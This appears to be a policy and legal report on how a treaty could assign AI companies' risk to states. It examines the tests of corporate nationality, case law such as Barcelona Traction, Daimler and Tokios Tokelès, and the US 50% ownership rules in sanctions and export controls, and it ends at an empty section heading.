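# Assigning AI companies' risk to states: corporate nationality, control and the movement of researchers

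## Why a company's AI risk has no obvious home state

Assigning AI companies' risk to states means deciding which country each company's contribution to global AI risk counts towards. The problem arises for any treaty that would base a state's duties on the danger its AI industry creates, for example by requiring more inspections or tighter limits on training for states whose companies build the riskiest systems. Such a treaty needs a risk metric, which measures how much each state contributes to global AI risk. But private companies, not governments, do most frontier AI development (building the most capable models), and a company can be incorporated in one country and have its managers in a second, its shareholders in a third and its computers in a fourth. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent, could plausibly count towards Britain or the United States.

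Treaties bind states. Durkee (2024) explains in *States, Firms, and Their Legal Fictions* that companies are not traditionally subjects of international law and so hold no duties under it, while national law lets them divide into parents and subsidiaries and reorganise to suit the friendliest jurisdiction. This matters more as the companies grow, and Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe AI developers as beginning to rival states in political, economic and technical power. A treaty can reach these companies only through a state, which then has to carry the duties. A government that expects the duties to be burdensome therefore has a reason to argue that a company belongs to another state.

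### Assignment is not attribution

In this report, assignment is bookkeeping, so counting a company's risk towards France does not imply that France did anything wrong. Attribution is a much narrower term from international law, for the rule that treats certain conduct as a state's own act.

The standard statement of the attribution rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. International law does not make a state responsible for what a person or company does merely because of nationality, residence or incorporation, although that would be the simplest rule. The Commission explained that this is partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account.

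Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs is the state's conduct, so if a defence ministry's own staff trained a model, the training would be an act of the state. Article 5 adds bodies, including private companies, that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Article 8 covers the conduct of private persons if the state instructed, directed or controlled that particular conduct.

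Article 8 is hard to satisfy. When Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, a rebel force, the International Court of Justice (the UN's principal court) held in 1986 that the contras' abuses would count as American acts only if Nicaragua proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. Heavy subsidies and general influence were not enough. State ownership is not enough either. The International Law Commission cites a state-owned oil company whose seizure of property was not attributed to the state because there was no proof that the state had used its shareholding to direct the seizure. Under these rules, a government could fund an AI laboratory, buy its models and hold some of its shares without the laboratory's ordinary commercial research becoming the government's act.

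The word "control" has two meanings here. Article 8 concerns a state's control over specific conduct. The control test for corporate nationality concerns general power over a company's decisions, which may belong to a private citizen with no link to any government. A company can therefore be American because an American controls it, even if nothing it does is attributable to the United States.

Some lawyers think the attribution rules are too narrow. Kristen Boon, in a chapter that Durkee summarises, argues that they presuppose a limited state and predate the outsourcing of prisons, immigration services and security to companies. But even a much broader attribution rule would be a poor basis for a risk metric, because much of the risk from private AI development would arise without any government having asked for it, and a metric limited to state acts would omit that risk.

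A state can still be in breach because of what private companies do if it fails in its duty of due diligence, which requires appropriate measures against harm from actors it can regulate. In the Commission's example, a state is not responsible for the seizure itself when a private crowd takes over an embassy, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building. The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It held that states must regulate private emitters under their jurisdiction, and that a state that neglects to do so is responsible for its own omission, so there is no need to attribute the emitter's conduct to the state. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Court also found a due diligence duty covering private actors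 in Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement.

The opinion is about the climate, so an AI treaty would have to include its own due diligence duty, or its parties would have to argue from analogy. That duty still wouldn't identify a home state, because several states may be able to regulate the same company at once: the state under whose law it was formed, the state where its executives work, and the state where its data centre stands. Each could owe due diligence over the part of the company it can regulate.

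The climate opinion is also useful because it separates measurement from fault. The Court observed in the United Nations text that climate scientists use "attribution" to mean estimating how much each cause contributed to an effect, whereas in law it means attaching conduct to a state. The Court also held that science can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, but did not specify how to calculate it. In a separate declaration described in Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, Judge Nolte stressed that science cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness. A risk metric for AI would likewise measure each state's contribution. It would need a rule for deciding which companies count toward which state, and the law of state responsibility does not supply one.

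### Five tests for where a company belongs

The law of corporate nationality has several such rules. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) identifies three classical tests: the place of incorporation, the "real seat" from which managers run the business, and control through voting shares. For AI companies, it helps to separate ownership from control and to add the place where the work physically happens, making five tests in total.

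Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law its founders formed it. The test gives a certain answer, which anyone can look up in a register. But founders choose the state, and can change it later with some paperwork. Shein, a fast-fashion company that began in Nanjing, made a Cayman Islands company the parent of its group in 2019, while its production stayed with garment factories in Guangzhou. Governments sometimes resist such moves. Milhaupt and colleagues note that Chinese regulators are reportedly demanding that domestic companies listing shares in Hong Kong incorporate there or on the mainland.

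The headquarters test assigns a company to the state from which managers run it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. The aim is to find where decisions are made. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of the test for domestic jurisdiction in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which places a company at its "nerve center", normally its head office. Before that ruling, several lower courts had compared a company's staff numbers and operations across US states, which was more thorough but slower and less predictable. Relocating executives costs more than reincorporating, though often not prohibitively more, and Shein also moved its headquarters to Singapore. The test is also ambiguous for a subsidiary, because its head office and its parent's may be in different countries.

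Under the ownership test, a company belongs to the state of those who hold its shares, either once their holding passes a threshold or in proportion to the size of the holding. This ties the company to the people who gain if it does well. An English court used ownership in 1953 when it denied a British-incorporated film company the benefits reserved for British ones. It did so because Americans owned 90% of the company, which had no significant assets or staff of its own. Any sale of shares can change the result, and in a listed company the proportions shift with ordinary trading, without any decision by the company.

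The control test assigns a company to the state of whoever can direct its decisions, through votes, contracts or other means. Its best-known case, *Daimler v. Continental Tyre* (1916), arose during the First World War and concerned a company formed in England whose directors and nearly all shareholders were German. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that control determined whether the company was an enemy under the law on trading with the enemy. A controller can change the company's assigned state without transferring any shares, by changing citizenship, as Shein's founder did when he became a Singaporean.

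Governments can also change who controls a company. Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company, was the largest shareholder in the Italian tyre maker Pirelli both before and after the Italian government used its "golden power", a legal power to intervene in strategic companies, to strip Sinochem of its governance rights. Control passed to an Italian shareholder, but the shareholdings did not change. The ownership and control tests, which had agreed on Pirelli's nationality, then gave different answers. Milhaupt and colleagues also see a newer "government influence" test emerging for leverage that a state holds without owning shares, which was the American worry about ByteDance and TikTok.

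Under the location test, activity belongs to the state where the computers or the staff are. The test reflects physical reach, since officials can inspect a building on their own territory or cut off its power. Similar, older measures include a United Nations index of how much of a company's assets, sales and employment lie abroad. Milhaupt and colleagues also describe an emerging "data seat" doctrine, which treats the location of data, and access to it, as a marker of nationality. Of the five tests, location tends to give the result that is hardest for a company to change. Shein changed its legal home, its headquarters and its founder's passport, but Western politicians still treated it as Chinese because of where its clothes came from. AI companies can move more easily than garment makers in one respect, since a company that rents its compute (the processing power used to train and run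 models) can rent it in another country next time. A data centre or an established research team is much harder to move. The computers and the staff may well be in different states, so the location test can assign the same activity to more than one state.

Legal systems often use different tests of corporate nationality for different purposes, as Milhaupt and colleagues observe, and one company can hold several nationalities at once. British law usually goes by place of incorporation, but in wartime it went by control. In American federal courts, a company is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its principal place of business. Private bodies also use several tests. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, includes Accenture, which is incorporated in Ireland, and Carnival, which is incorporated in Panama. The index's publisher considers incorporation,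 operational headquarters and stock exchange listing, ignores incorporation where it judges the legal home a "domicile of convenience", and refers conflicts to a committee.

A precedent from tax law or wartime trading bans cannot simply transfer to an AI treaty, because it was made to settle a question about tax or about enemies. The drafters would have to say what their own test is for. Control and location seem relevant if the aim is to put duties on whichever state can actually reduce the risk, while ownership seems relevant if the aim is to charge those who profit from it. Much of any dispute over the tests would probably be about which of these aims the treaty should have.

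### Weights, gaps and double counting

Whatever test the drafters choose, the arithmetic has the same form. Let $r_c$ be the risk of company $c$, in whatever unit the treaty uses; how to measure it is a separate problem, and the formula takes it as given. Let $w_{c,s}$ be the weight that links company $c$ to state $s$, a number from 0 to 1. The total for state $s$ is then

$$R_s = \sum_c w_{c,s}\, r_c .$$

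The incorporation test gives each company a weight of 1 for a single state and 0 for all others. Proportional ownership gives fractions. If the weights for each company add up to one across all states, so that $\sum_s w_{c,s} = 1$, then the national totals add up to the risk of all the companies together:

$$\sum_s R_s = \sum_c r_c \sum_s w_{c,s} = \sum_c r_c .$$

If a company's weights across states add up to less than one, some of its risk is assigned to no state, and if they add up to more than one, some of it is counted twice.

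Both errors can happen to the same company. Suppose a company with a risk of 10 units is incorporated in state A and managed from state B, and the treaty lets each state pick its own test.

| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B | Risk counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses headquarters, B uses incorporation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A uses incorporation, B uses headquarters | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Both use incorporation | 1 | 0 | 10 |
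| Both use headquarters | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The treaty splits the company equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

In the top row, each government uses a legitimate legal test to assign the risk to the other, so neither counts the 10 units. If the treaty required one inspection per unit, there would be no inspections. In the next row, the two states have swapped tests, so both count the same 10 units and together they must carry out 20 inspections for a risk that warrants 10.

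Even when states use the same test, they can still miss a company or count it twice. Suppose investors in state A and investors in state B each own half of a company. If both states require ownership of more than 50%, neither counts the company, but if the threshold is 25%, both do. Counting the company in proportion to ownership, half in each state, avoids both errors, provided that someone can trace all the shareholders.

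The drafters also cannot fix the totals afterwards by converting them to percentages. Suppose state C has only one company, which also has a risk of 10 and is counted once. C's true share is one half. If the first company is counted twice, C's share falls to 10 out of 30, or a third. If the first company is assigned to no state, C's share rises to 100%.

Shares of a global total must add up to one, but state responsibility has no such constraint. The International Law Commission accepts that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, and each state answers for its own breach. Requiring shares to add up to one rules out only arithmetic errors, since weights that assigned every AI company in the world to the Cayman Islands would also meet the requirement.

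## Barcelona Traction and investment treaties: the place of incorporation

The leading authority for the incorporation test in international law is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The case was about diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim against another state for injuring one of its own nationals. Belgium brought a claim against Spain over the ruin of a company that was incorporated in Canada but had mostly Belgian shareholders.

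### A Canadian company with Belgian shareholders

Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. Its subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the rest Spanish, built a power system in Catalonia and supplied most of the region's electricity by the time the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Belgium said that its nationals had come to own most of Barcelona Traction's shares some years after the First World War and still held 88% in 1962.

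The company had borrowed in pesetas and in sterling. It stopped paying interest during the civil war, and afterwards the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume the sterling payments. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the sterling bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so three days later. Officials dismissed the subsidiaries' senior managers. The bankruptcy trustees then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, issued new ones, and obtained decisions moving the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In 1952 they auctioned the new shares to a newly formed Spanish company.

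Canada protested on the company's behalf for several years and then stopped, apparently because it preferred the private parties to negotiate. Belgium brought a claim to the Court on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders, asking for 88% of the company's net value. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, without deciding whether Spain had acted unlawfully.

### Why Belgium could not claim

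The Court's main reason was that a company is a separate legal person from its shareholders. Spain's measures were directed at the company. The shareholders lost money as a result, but the Court held that harm to their interests could not support a claim unless their rights were also infringed. It compared them to creditors, who also lose money when someone ruins their debtor but cannot claim compensation for it. Belgium might have succeeded if Spain had infringed the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to a declared dividend or to vote at general meetings, but Belgium did not base its case on those rights.

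The right to claim for the company belonged to its own state. Under the traditional rule, the Court said, that is the state under whose law the company is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. Some governments required further ties before they would protect a company, such as management on their territory or a substantial national shareholding, but no absolute test of a "genuine connection" had gained general acceptance.

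The judgment gives weaker support than this suggests for treating incorporation alone as enough to establish nationality. Neither Belgium nor Spain disputed that the company was Canadian, and the Court listed several ties to Canada besides incorporation. The company had been under Canadian law for more than fifty years, had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada, had held board meetings there for many years, and was listed in Canadian tax records. The Court therefore did not have to decide how to treat a company whose only link to a state was being incorporated there.

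Belgium also argued that fairness required letting it claim, since Canada had stopped pressing the case. The Court answered that if shareholders' states could claim, there would be too many claimants. It saw no fair way to set a threshold, because if Belgium could claim when its nationals owned 88% of the shares, a state whose nationals owned a single share could claim too. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so the list of possible claimants would keep changing. Settlements would also be insecure, because Spain might agree compensation with Canada and then face a new claim from a shareholders' state on the same facts. A person with more than one nationality can also be protected by more than one state, but those states are few and usually easy to identify.

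The opposite danger is that no state can claim on a company's behalf. The Court considered whether foreign investments belong to the investing country's economy, so that damage to them injures the state directly. It noted that proving which economy an investment belongs to is sometimes very difficult. A test that required such proof could create this danger.

Canada's withdrawal did not give Belgium the right to protect the company. A state may protect its companies or decline to, including for political reasons, and it keeps the right even when it does not use it. The Court did not think this unfair to investors, because people who set up a company abroad often do so for tax or other advantages and could fairly bear the accompanying risk that the foreign state would not protect it.

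The International Court of Justice left several exceptions open. It considered whether shareholders' states might claim if the company no longer existed in law or if its own state lacked the capacity to act for it, but found that neither was true in this case. It mentioned, without endorsing, a theory that the shareholders' state may step in when the company's own state is the wrongdoer. It also accepted that international law may sometimes "lift the corporate veil", or look past a company to the people behind it, for instance to stop fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. Governments had looked past companies in this way when dealing with enemy property in both world wars, but the Court treated those measures as a special case that offered no guidance for ordinary claims. States could also agree on different rules by treaty.

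### Foreign control under the ICSID Convention

Many states have done so. A bilateral investment treaty typically lets an investor from one state bring an arbitration claim directly against the other, without depending on its own government. Many of these claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), created by a 1965 convention drawn up by the World Bank's executive directors. ICSID hears disputes between a state and a national of another state, so its tribunals also have to determine a company's nationality.

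Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention gives a company two ways to qualify. It can have the nationality of a member state other than the one it is suing, though the Convention does not say how to determine that nationality. Or it can have the nationality of the state it is suing, if the parties have agreed to treat it as foreign "because of foreign control". Aron Broches, a principal architect of the Convention, explained that governments often require foreign investors to operate through a local company. Without the second route, a large part of foreign investment would have fallen outside the Convention.

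Both routes came up when Tokios Tokelės, a Lithuanian publishing and printing company, brought a claim against Ukraine in 2002. It had set up a Ukrainian subsidiary, Taki spravy, in 1994 and said it had invested more than $6.5 million there. It alleged that the Ukrainian authorities had harassed the subsidiary with tax investigations, lawsuits and seizures of documents after the parent published a book favourable to Yulia Tymoshenko, an opposition politician. The subsidiary was also a claimant at first but withdrew after ICSID pointed out that Ukraine and Lithuania had not agreed to treat it as Lithuanian. The parent was then the only claimant. Ukrainians owned 99% of its shares and made up two-thirds of its management, so Ukraine objected that its own citizens were in effect suing it.

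In ICSID's *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine, Decision on Jurisdiction* (2004), two of the three arbitrators let the claim proceed. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania counted any entity lawfully established in Lithuania as a Lithuanian investor, and Tokios Tokelės met that definition. The treaty used a control test only to bring in companies from third countries, and the majority inferred that the drafters would have applied it to Lithuanian companies too if they had wanted to. The majority read Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention the same way, as using foreign control only to admit more claimants and never to exclude any. It also found no abuse that would justify lifting the corporate veil, since the company was founded in 1989, about six years before the treaty came into force.

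Prosper Weil, the French law professor who chaired the tribunal, took the unusual step of dissenting from both his colleagues. As one of Spain's lawyers in *Barcelona Traction*, he had defended the position that shareholders' nationality gave their state no claim. In his *Dissenting Opinion* he called the veil-lifting part of that judgment irrelevant because the ICSID Convention has its own purpose, to protect international investment. He thought Ukrainians had invested Ukrainian money in Ukraine, and routing it through a Lithuanian company did not make it foreign. He argued that the two governments could narrow ICSID's jurisdiction in their treaty but not widen it, so the tribunal should have examined the Convention before their definition of an investor.

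Weil also drew the opposite lesson from Article 25(2)(b). He argued that if the article puts economic reality above legal form by looking past a local company to the foreign investor behind it, the same principle should exclude a foreign company with only domestic investors behind it. He warned that governments might otherwise stay out of ICSID.

The majority reads the text more convincingly, since the two governments wrote a definition and could have added an exception to it. But Weil better explains why the Convention requires a foreign investor at all. Some other tribunals have looked beyond formal nationality. In *Loewen v. United States*, a Canadian company in bankruptcy passed its claim to a new Canadian company owned by an American one, and the tribunal held that the claim had become American. The *Tokios Tokelės* majority remarked that the *Loewen* tribunal had lifted the corporate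 veil while denying that it did so.

### Denial of benefits and late restructuring

Governments can avoid the result in *Tokios Tokelės* with a denial-of-benefits clause. Such a clause lets a state refuse a treaty's protection to a company from the other state, normally only if outsiders control the company and it has no substantial business activities where it is incorporated. The clause in Ukraine's treaty with the United States covers control by nationals of a third country. The clause in the treaty between the United States and Argentina also covers control by the refusing state's own nationals, which is the kind of control Ukraine objected to in *Tokios Tokelės*.

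The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania had no such clause for Lithuanian companies, and the majority treated the omission as deliberate. Even a broad clause might not have helped Ukraine, because the majority thought the company's accounts, employment records and publications appeared to show substantial business in Lithuania.

Tribunals can also reject a claim if a company restructured too late. Australia announced in 2010 that it would require plain packaging for tobacco. In February 2011 the Philip Morris group made a Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia, the sole shareholder of its Australian entities (Kofman and Williams, *Philip Morris Asia Limited v Australia*). This gave the group access to an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The Australian parliament passed the packaging law on 21 November 2011 and, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2016), Philip Morris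 Asia served its notice of arbitration the same day.

In December 2015 the tribunal declined to hear the claim. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the tribunal accepted that restructuring to obtain a treaty's benefits is not illegitimate in itself, but found it an abuse to do so when the dispute was already foreseeable. Philip Morris Asia remained a Hong Kong company, but it could not use the treaty for this dispute.

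### When nationality brings duties instead of rights

In each of these cases, a government or company wanted the nationality in question. Belgium wanted to bring a claim on behalf of Barcelona Traction's shareholders, and Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong owner. Under a risk metric, nationality would bring duties that governments and companies would have a reason to escape, although governments would still want the tax revenue and companies would still want a government's support. Safeguards against claiming a nationality too freely may therefore do little to stop companies and governments from avoiding one.

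Separate legal personality matters much less for a risk metric than it did in Barcelona Traction. There it settled who owned a right to sue, but a risk metric does not depend on whose rights anyone infringed. The Court also observed that only the company, through its directors or managers, can act on corporate matters, and that an individual shareholder ordinarily cannot. That reasoning does apply to AI companies. Someone with a few shares in one cannot stop a training run, and that person's government cannot stop it by pressuring them. This is a good reason not to assign risk by small shareholdings, but it is no reason to prefer the place of incorporation, because the directors and managers may work somewhere else.

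Of the Court's reasons, its concern about competing claims applies best to assigning AI companies' risk. States would now be trying to avoid responsibility for a company, so the more likely error is that no state would be responsible for it, but the parties would still need one rule that gives a definite answer. Shareholders' nationality would be as awkward a basis for duties as it was for claims, because shares are scattered and often traded.

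The Court's difficulty with thresholds is easier to solve when assigning risk, because risk can be divided among states, while a state either can or cannot bring a claim. If Barcelona Traction had been an AI company with a risk of 10 units, proportional ownership would have given Belgium a weight of 0.88 and added 8.8 units to its total. It would still be hard to prove who owned the shares. Spain denied that they were really Belgian, partly because American nominees (people who hold shares on someone else's behalf) had held large blocks of them during the Second World War. Under a treaty that imposed burdens, the shareholders' own government would make that argument instead, and the company might have little reason to help disprove it.

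The argument from the founders' free choice fails for AI companies. The Court could fairly hold investors to the drawbacks of Canadian incorporation because the investors themselves bore them. If an AI company chooses a state that neglects its duties, much of the added danger falls on other people. A state with a treaty duty to inspect a company would also lack Canada's freedom to drop the matter.

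The exceptions matter more when nationality brings burdens. Lifting the corporate veil to prevent evasion was a side issue in a case about compensation for investors, but here evasion is an obvious danger. The exception for a state that lacks the capacity to act would also need to be wider. The Court was concerned with legal capacity, which Canada had. A small state where an AI company is registered may have full legal power over the company but no inspectors, and the company may have no offices or data centres there to inspect.

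An AI treaty could adapt the denial-of-benefits clause to deal with this. If outsiders control a company and it has no substantial activity where it is incorporated, the treaty could assign its risk to the controller's state. Existing clauses are optional, which works because a state can escape a claim by invoking one. The adapted clause would have to apply automatically, since the controller's state would have little reason to volunteer. It would also have to specify which state is assigned the company's risk, because a metric that only disregarded the company's chosen nationality would assign the risk to no state. The *Philip Morris* tribunal didn't face this problem because it could dismiss the claim. The drafters would also need to define "substantial", or a company might avoid the clause by renting an office and hiring a few people.

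The foreseeability test from *Philip Morris* would be harder to adapt. Once governments were openly negotiating an AI treaty, every AI company could foresee the duties, so any later move might look abusive, even one made for ordinary commercial reasons. It would be simpler to set a fixed date and count any company that reincorporated after it towards its old state for some years. This makes sense if only the registration has moved, but if the managers, researchers and computers have left too, the old state would have duties for a company it could no longer inspect.

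Weil's approach fits a risk metric better than the majority's because he was objecting to people who use a foreign company to escape their own country's law and courts. But an AI treaty's drafters could not count on arbitrators to adopt it. If the treaty defined a state's companies simply as those established under that state's law, a tribunal that followed the *Tokios Tokelės* majority would probably apply the definition as written, even to a company whose owners and managers were all in another country.

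## The 50 percent rules: ownership and control in sanctions and export law

Sanctions and export controls resemble a risk metric more closely than investment treaties do, because they impose burdens that companies want to avoid. Governments therefore often consider who owns or controls a company, not only where it is incorporated. American rules mostly depend on who owns at least half of a company, while British and European rules also depend on who controls it.

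### An English company under German control

The wartime case behind the control test is the House of Lords' *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916). Continental's English company was registered in 1905 and sold German-made tyres in Britain. Its German parent held 23,398 of its 25,000 shares, and other Germans held all but one of the rest. The last share belonged to the company's secretary, a German-born naturalised British subject. When war broke out in 1914, three of the four directors were living in Germany, and the fourth left to join them.

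That October the company sued Daimler for about £5,600 for goods supplied before the war. Daimler argued that paying would amount to trading with the enemy. The lower courts ordered Daimler to pay because they regarded the company as an English legal person, whoever its shareholders were.

The House of Lords reversed that decision because nobody with authority had started the lawsuit, which is a narrower ground than the case's reputation suggests. The directors had become enemies and could not use their powers, and they had never properly authorised the secretary to sue. Lord Parker admitted that the House therefore did not strictly need to decide whether an English company could be an enemy. He discussed the question anyway because of its importance, and three other judges agreed with his answer.

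Under the law on trading with the enemy, even a British subject could count as an enemy if he chose to live in enemy territory. A company does not live anywhere, so Lord Parker used control as the equivalent. An English company trading through agents in Britain was presumed to be a friend unless the people in actual control of its affairs lived in an enemy country or took instructions from enemies. The shareholders' nationality was evidence of who was in control, and stronger evidence if enemies held most of the shares, but it could not settle the question by itself.

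Lords Shaw and Parmoor agreed that the lawsuit was unauthorised but did not think the company was an enemy. Lord Parmoor pointed out that the war had suspended the Germans' rights to direct the company, and that any company official who dealt with them risked prosecution. This is a serious objection if control means the current power to direct decisions. Italy later took a similar step in peacetime, stripping Sinochem of its governance rights in Pirelli. A treaty with a control test would have to specify whether such a measure changes the state to which a company is assigned.

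The judges also differed over whether it mattered who profited. The Earl of Halsbury compared the company to an English-made bag with gold for the enemy inside. Lord Parker saw no reason to stop a company from trading just because German shareholders might collect their share of the profits after the war.

Lord Parker declined to set a percentage. Half of a company's shareholders might be enemies but hold only a sixth of its shares. He thought only a legislature, not a court, could draw a fixed line, and that it would be a misfortune if everyone dealing with a British company had to investigate its shareholders first. American sanctions law now has a fixed line, and people who deal with foreign companies have to investigate those companies' shareholders.

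### How the Treasury counts to 50 percent

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal. Anyone on the list could get around this by trading through an unlisted company, so OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, even if it is not listed.

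OFAC adds together the holdings of different blocked persons, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25% each. It also counts indirect holdings, but only those held through a company that is itself blocked. All the shares a blocked company owns in other companies count as a blocked person's shares. If blocked persons own less than half of a company, none of its shareholdings count, not even a part proportionate to their stake, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains.

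Suppose a listed person, P, owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. A is blocked because P owns half of it, and B is blocked because A owns half of it. But P's economic stake in B, the fraction of B's profits that would reach P if both companies paid out everything, is only $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$.

Suppose instead that P owns 25% of A and 25% of another company, A2, and that A and A2 each own half of company C. No other listed person is involved. Neither A nor A2 is blocked, so their shares in C do not count and C is not blocked. P's economic stake in C is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the same as in B. OFAC reaches the same results for both structures, using these percentages, in FAQ 401 of its published guidance on the rule.

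The difference comes from rounding. Let $o_{ij}$ be the fraction of company $j$ that owner $i$ holds directly. The Treasury's method starts with the listed persons and adds any company $j$ for which

$$\sum_{i\ \text{blocked}} o_{ij} \ge 0.5,$$

then repeats the step until no more companies qualify. P's economic stake $v_j$ in company $j$ follows a different formula,

$$v_j = \sum_i v_i\, o_{ij},$$

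where $v_i$ is 1 for P and 0 for unconnected investors. The Treasury's method in effect rounds each company up to 1 or down to 0 before moving to the next one. Over several companies, the rounding can move the result a long way from the economic stake.

| Structure | P's economic stake in the last company | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| P owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| P owns 25% each of A and A2, and each of them owns 50% of C | 25% | No |
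| P owns 50% of the first of five companies, and each owns 50% of the next | 3.1% | Yes |
| P owns 49% of A and 49% of C, and A owns the other 51% of C | 74% | No |

In the last row, P's 49% of C falls just short of the threshold, and A's 51% does not count because P owns less than half of A. P would very probably still control C. In most sanctions programmes, control alone does not block a company, though in 2014 OFAC named Cuba and Sudan as programmes with broader coverage. OFAC advises caution in dealing with companies that blocked persons may control by means other than ownership, and warns that it may list those companies later. A treaty that used a threshold would need a similar power to list companies like C, and its parties would have to agree on who held it.

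### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, adopted a version of the Treasury's method in September 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them many American goods. Before the change, these restrictions applied to a listed company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too.

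BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it was concerned listed companies could create new foreign companies to get around the restrictions, while it had to keep publishing new rules to add them. The Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It also covers companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users and by some parties on the Treasury's sanctions list.

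Listed companies do not all face the same restrictions. When several of them together own at least 50% of another company, BIS applies the strictest owner's restrictions to it. In BIS's example, supplying Company A with any item subject to American export rules requires a licence, which BIS will presumptively refuse. Supplying Company B requires a licence for fewer items, and BIS considers applications case by case. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, so C faces A's restrictions. C would face them even if A owned 15% and B owned 35%. In that case, if C owned half of Company D, D would normally face A's restrictions too, although A's economic stake in D would be only 7.5%.

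This most-restrictive-owner rule suits export controls because strictness, unlike shares of risk, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. It would make little sense in a risk metric, where it could assign all of a company's risk to the state of a 15% shareholder. BIS can add a Chinese company's 30% stake to a Russian company's 20% because it only needs to know whether restricted parties own at least half, but a risk metric would also have to add up each state's holdings separately.

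According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the Affiliates Rule excludes American companies even if a listed party owns half or more of them. The rule would therefore treat an American subsidiary and a Singaporean subsidiary of the same listed Chinese company differently, even if their ownership was identical. A treaty could let each state make this kind of exception for companies formed on its own territory only if it also required the state to count those companies.

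Like the Treasury, BIS does not treat control alone as enough to bring a company under its rule, but it treats a large minority holding or shared directors as a "red flag" that calls for further checks. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exemption before it ships. Because unclear ownership can delay a sale, the customer has a reason to disclose its owners. A risk metric could create the same incentive by assigning undisclosed holdings to whichever state the available evidence pointed to, until the company proved otherwise.

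### What the chip industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to delay and narrow the rule. It counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List alone and estimated that the rule would add thousands of companies, possibly tens of thousands. It said many would be subsidiaries in unrelated civilian businesses, buying ordinary products easily available from foreign suppliers. The association argued that American companies would lose those sales without keeping anything important from a listed company.

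BIS can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner, which partly answers the charge that the rule is too broad. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) also estimated that a year without the rule would save only 245 licence applications, far fewer than one would expect from the association's numbers. The two estimates are compatible, because the association was counting affected companies and many exporters might drop a customer instead of applying for a licence.

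On compliance costs, BIS argued that exporters should already be checking for 50% ownership under the Treasury's rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that the Treasury's sanctions generally apply to dealings by Americans, whereas BIS's controls apply to American goods and technology abroad, even when only foreigners are involved. It also said that commercial databases give conflicting ownership information, and that in some countries researching a company's military links could count as espionage. The same lack of information would probably make an AI treaty harder to enforce, although governments can demand ownership records that an exporter cannot.

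Another objection was that the rule can be easy to escape. A listed company stays restricted until BIS removes it from the list, but an affiliate can avoid the restrictions by changing its ownership. A sale that cuts a listed party's stake from 50% to 49% is enough, unless the affiliate is acting as a front or agent for that party. BIS defended 50% as a figure exporters already knew and noted that it could still list companies below the threshold by name. It also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

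BIS has not answered those comments. It suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China reached a trade truce. In return, China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS then extended the suspension to the same date in a notice published on 9 November 2026, again without considering the comments. The rule will return automatically when the suspension ends unless BIS acts.

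The legal effect of owning half of a company therefore changed twice in under two months in 2025, even where ownership stayed the same. This shows a risk for a treaty, because a government that can suspend its ownership test can trade it for something else. A common rule that no party could suspend alone would reduce that risk.

### How far a president controls companies

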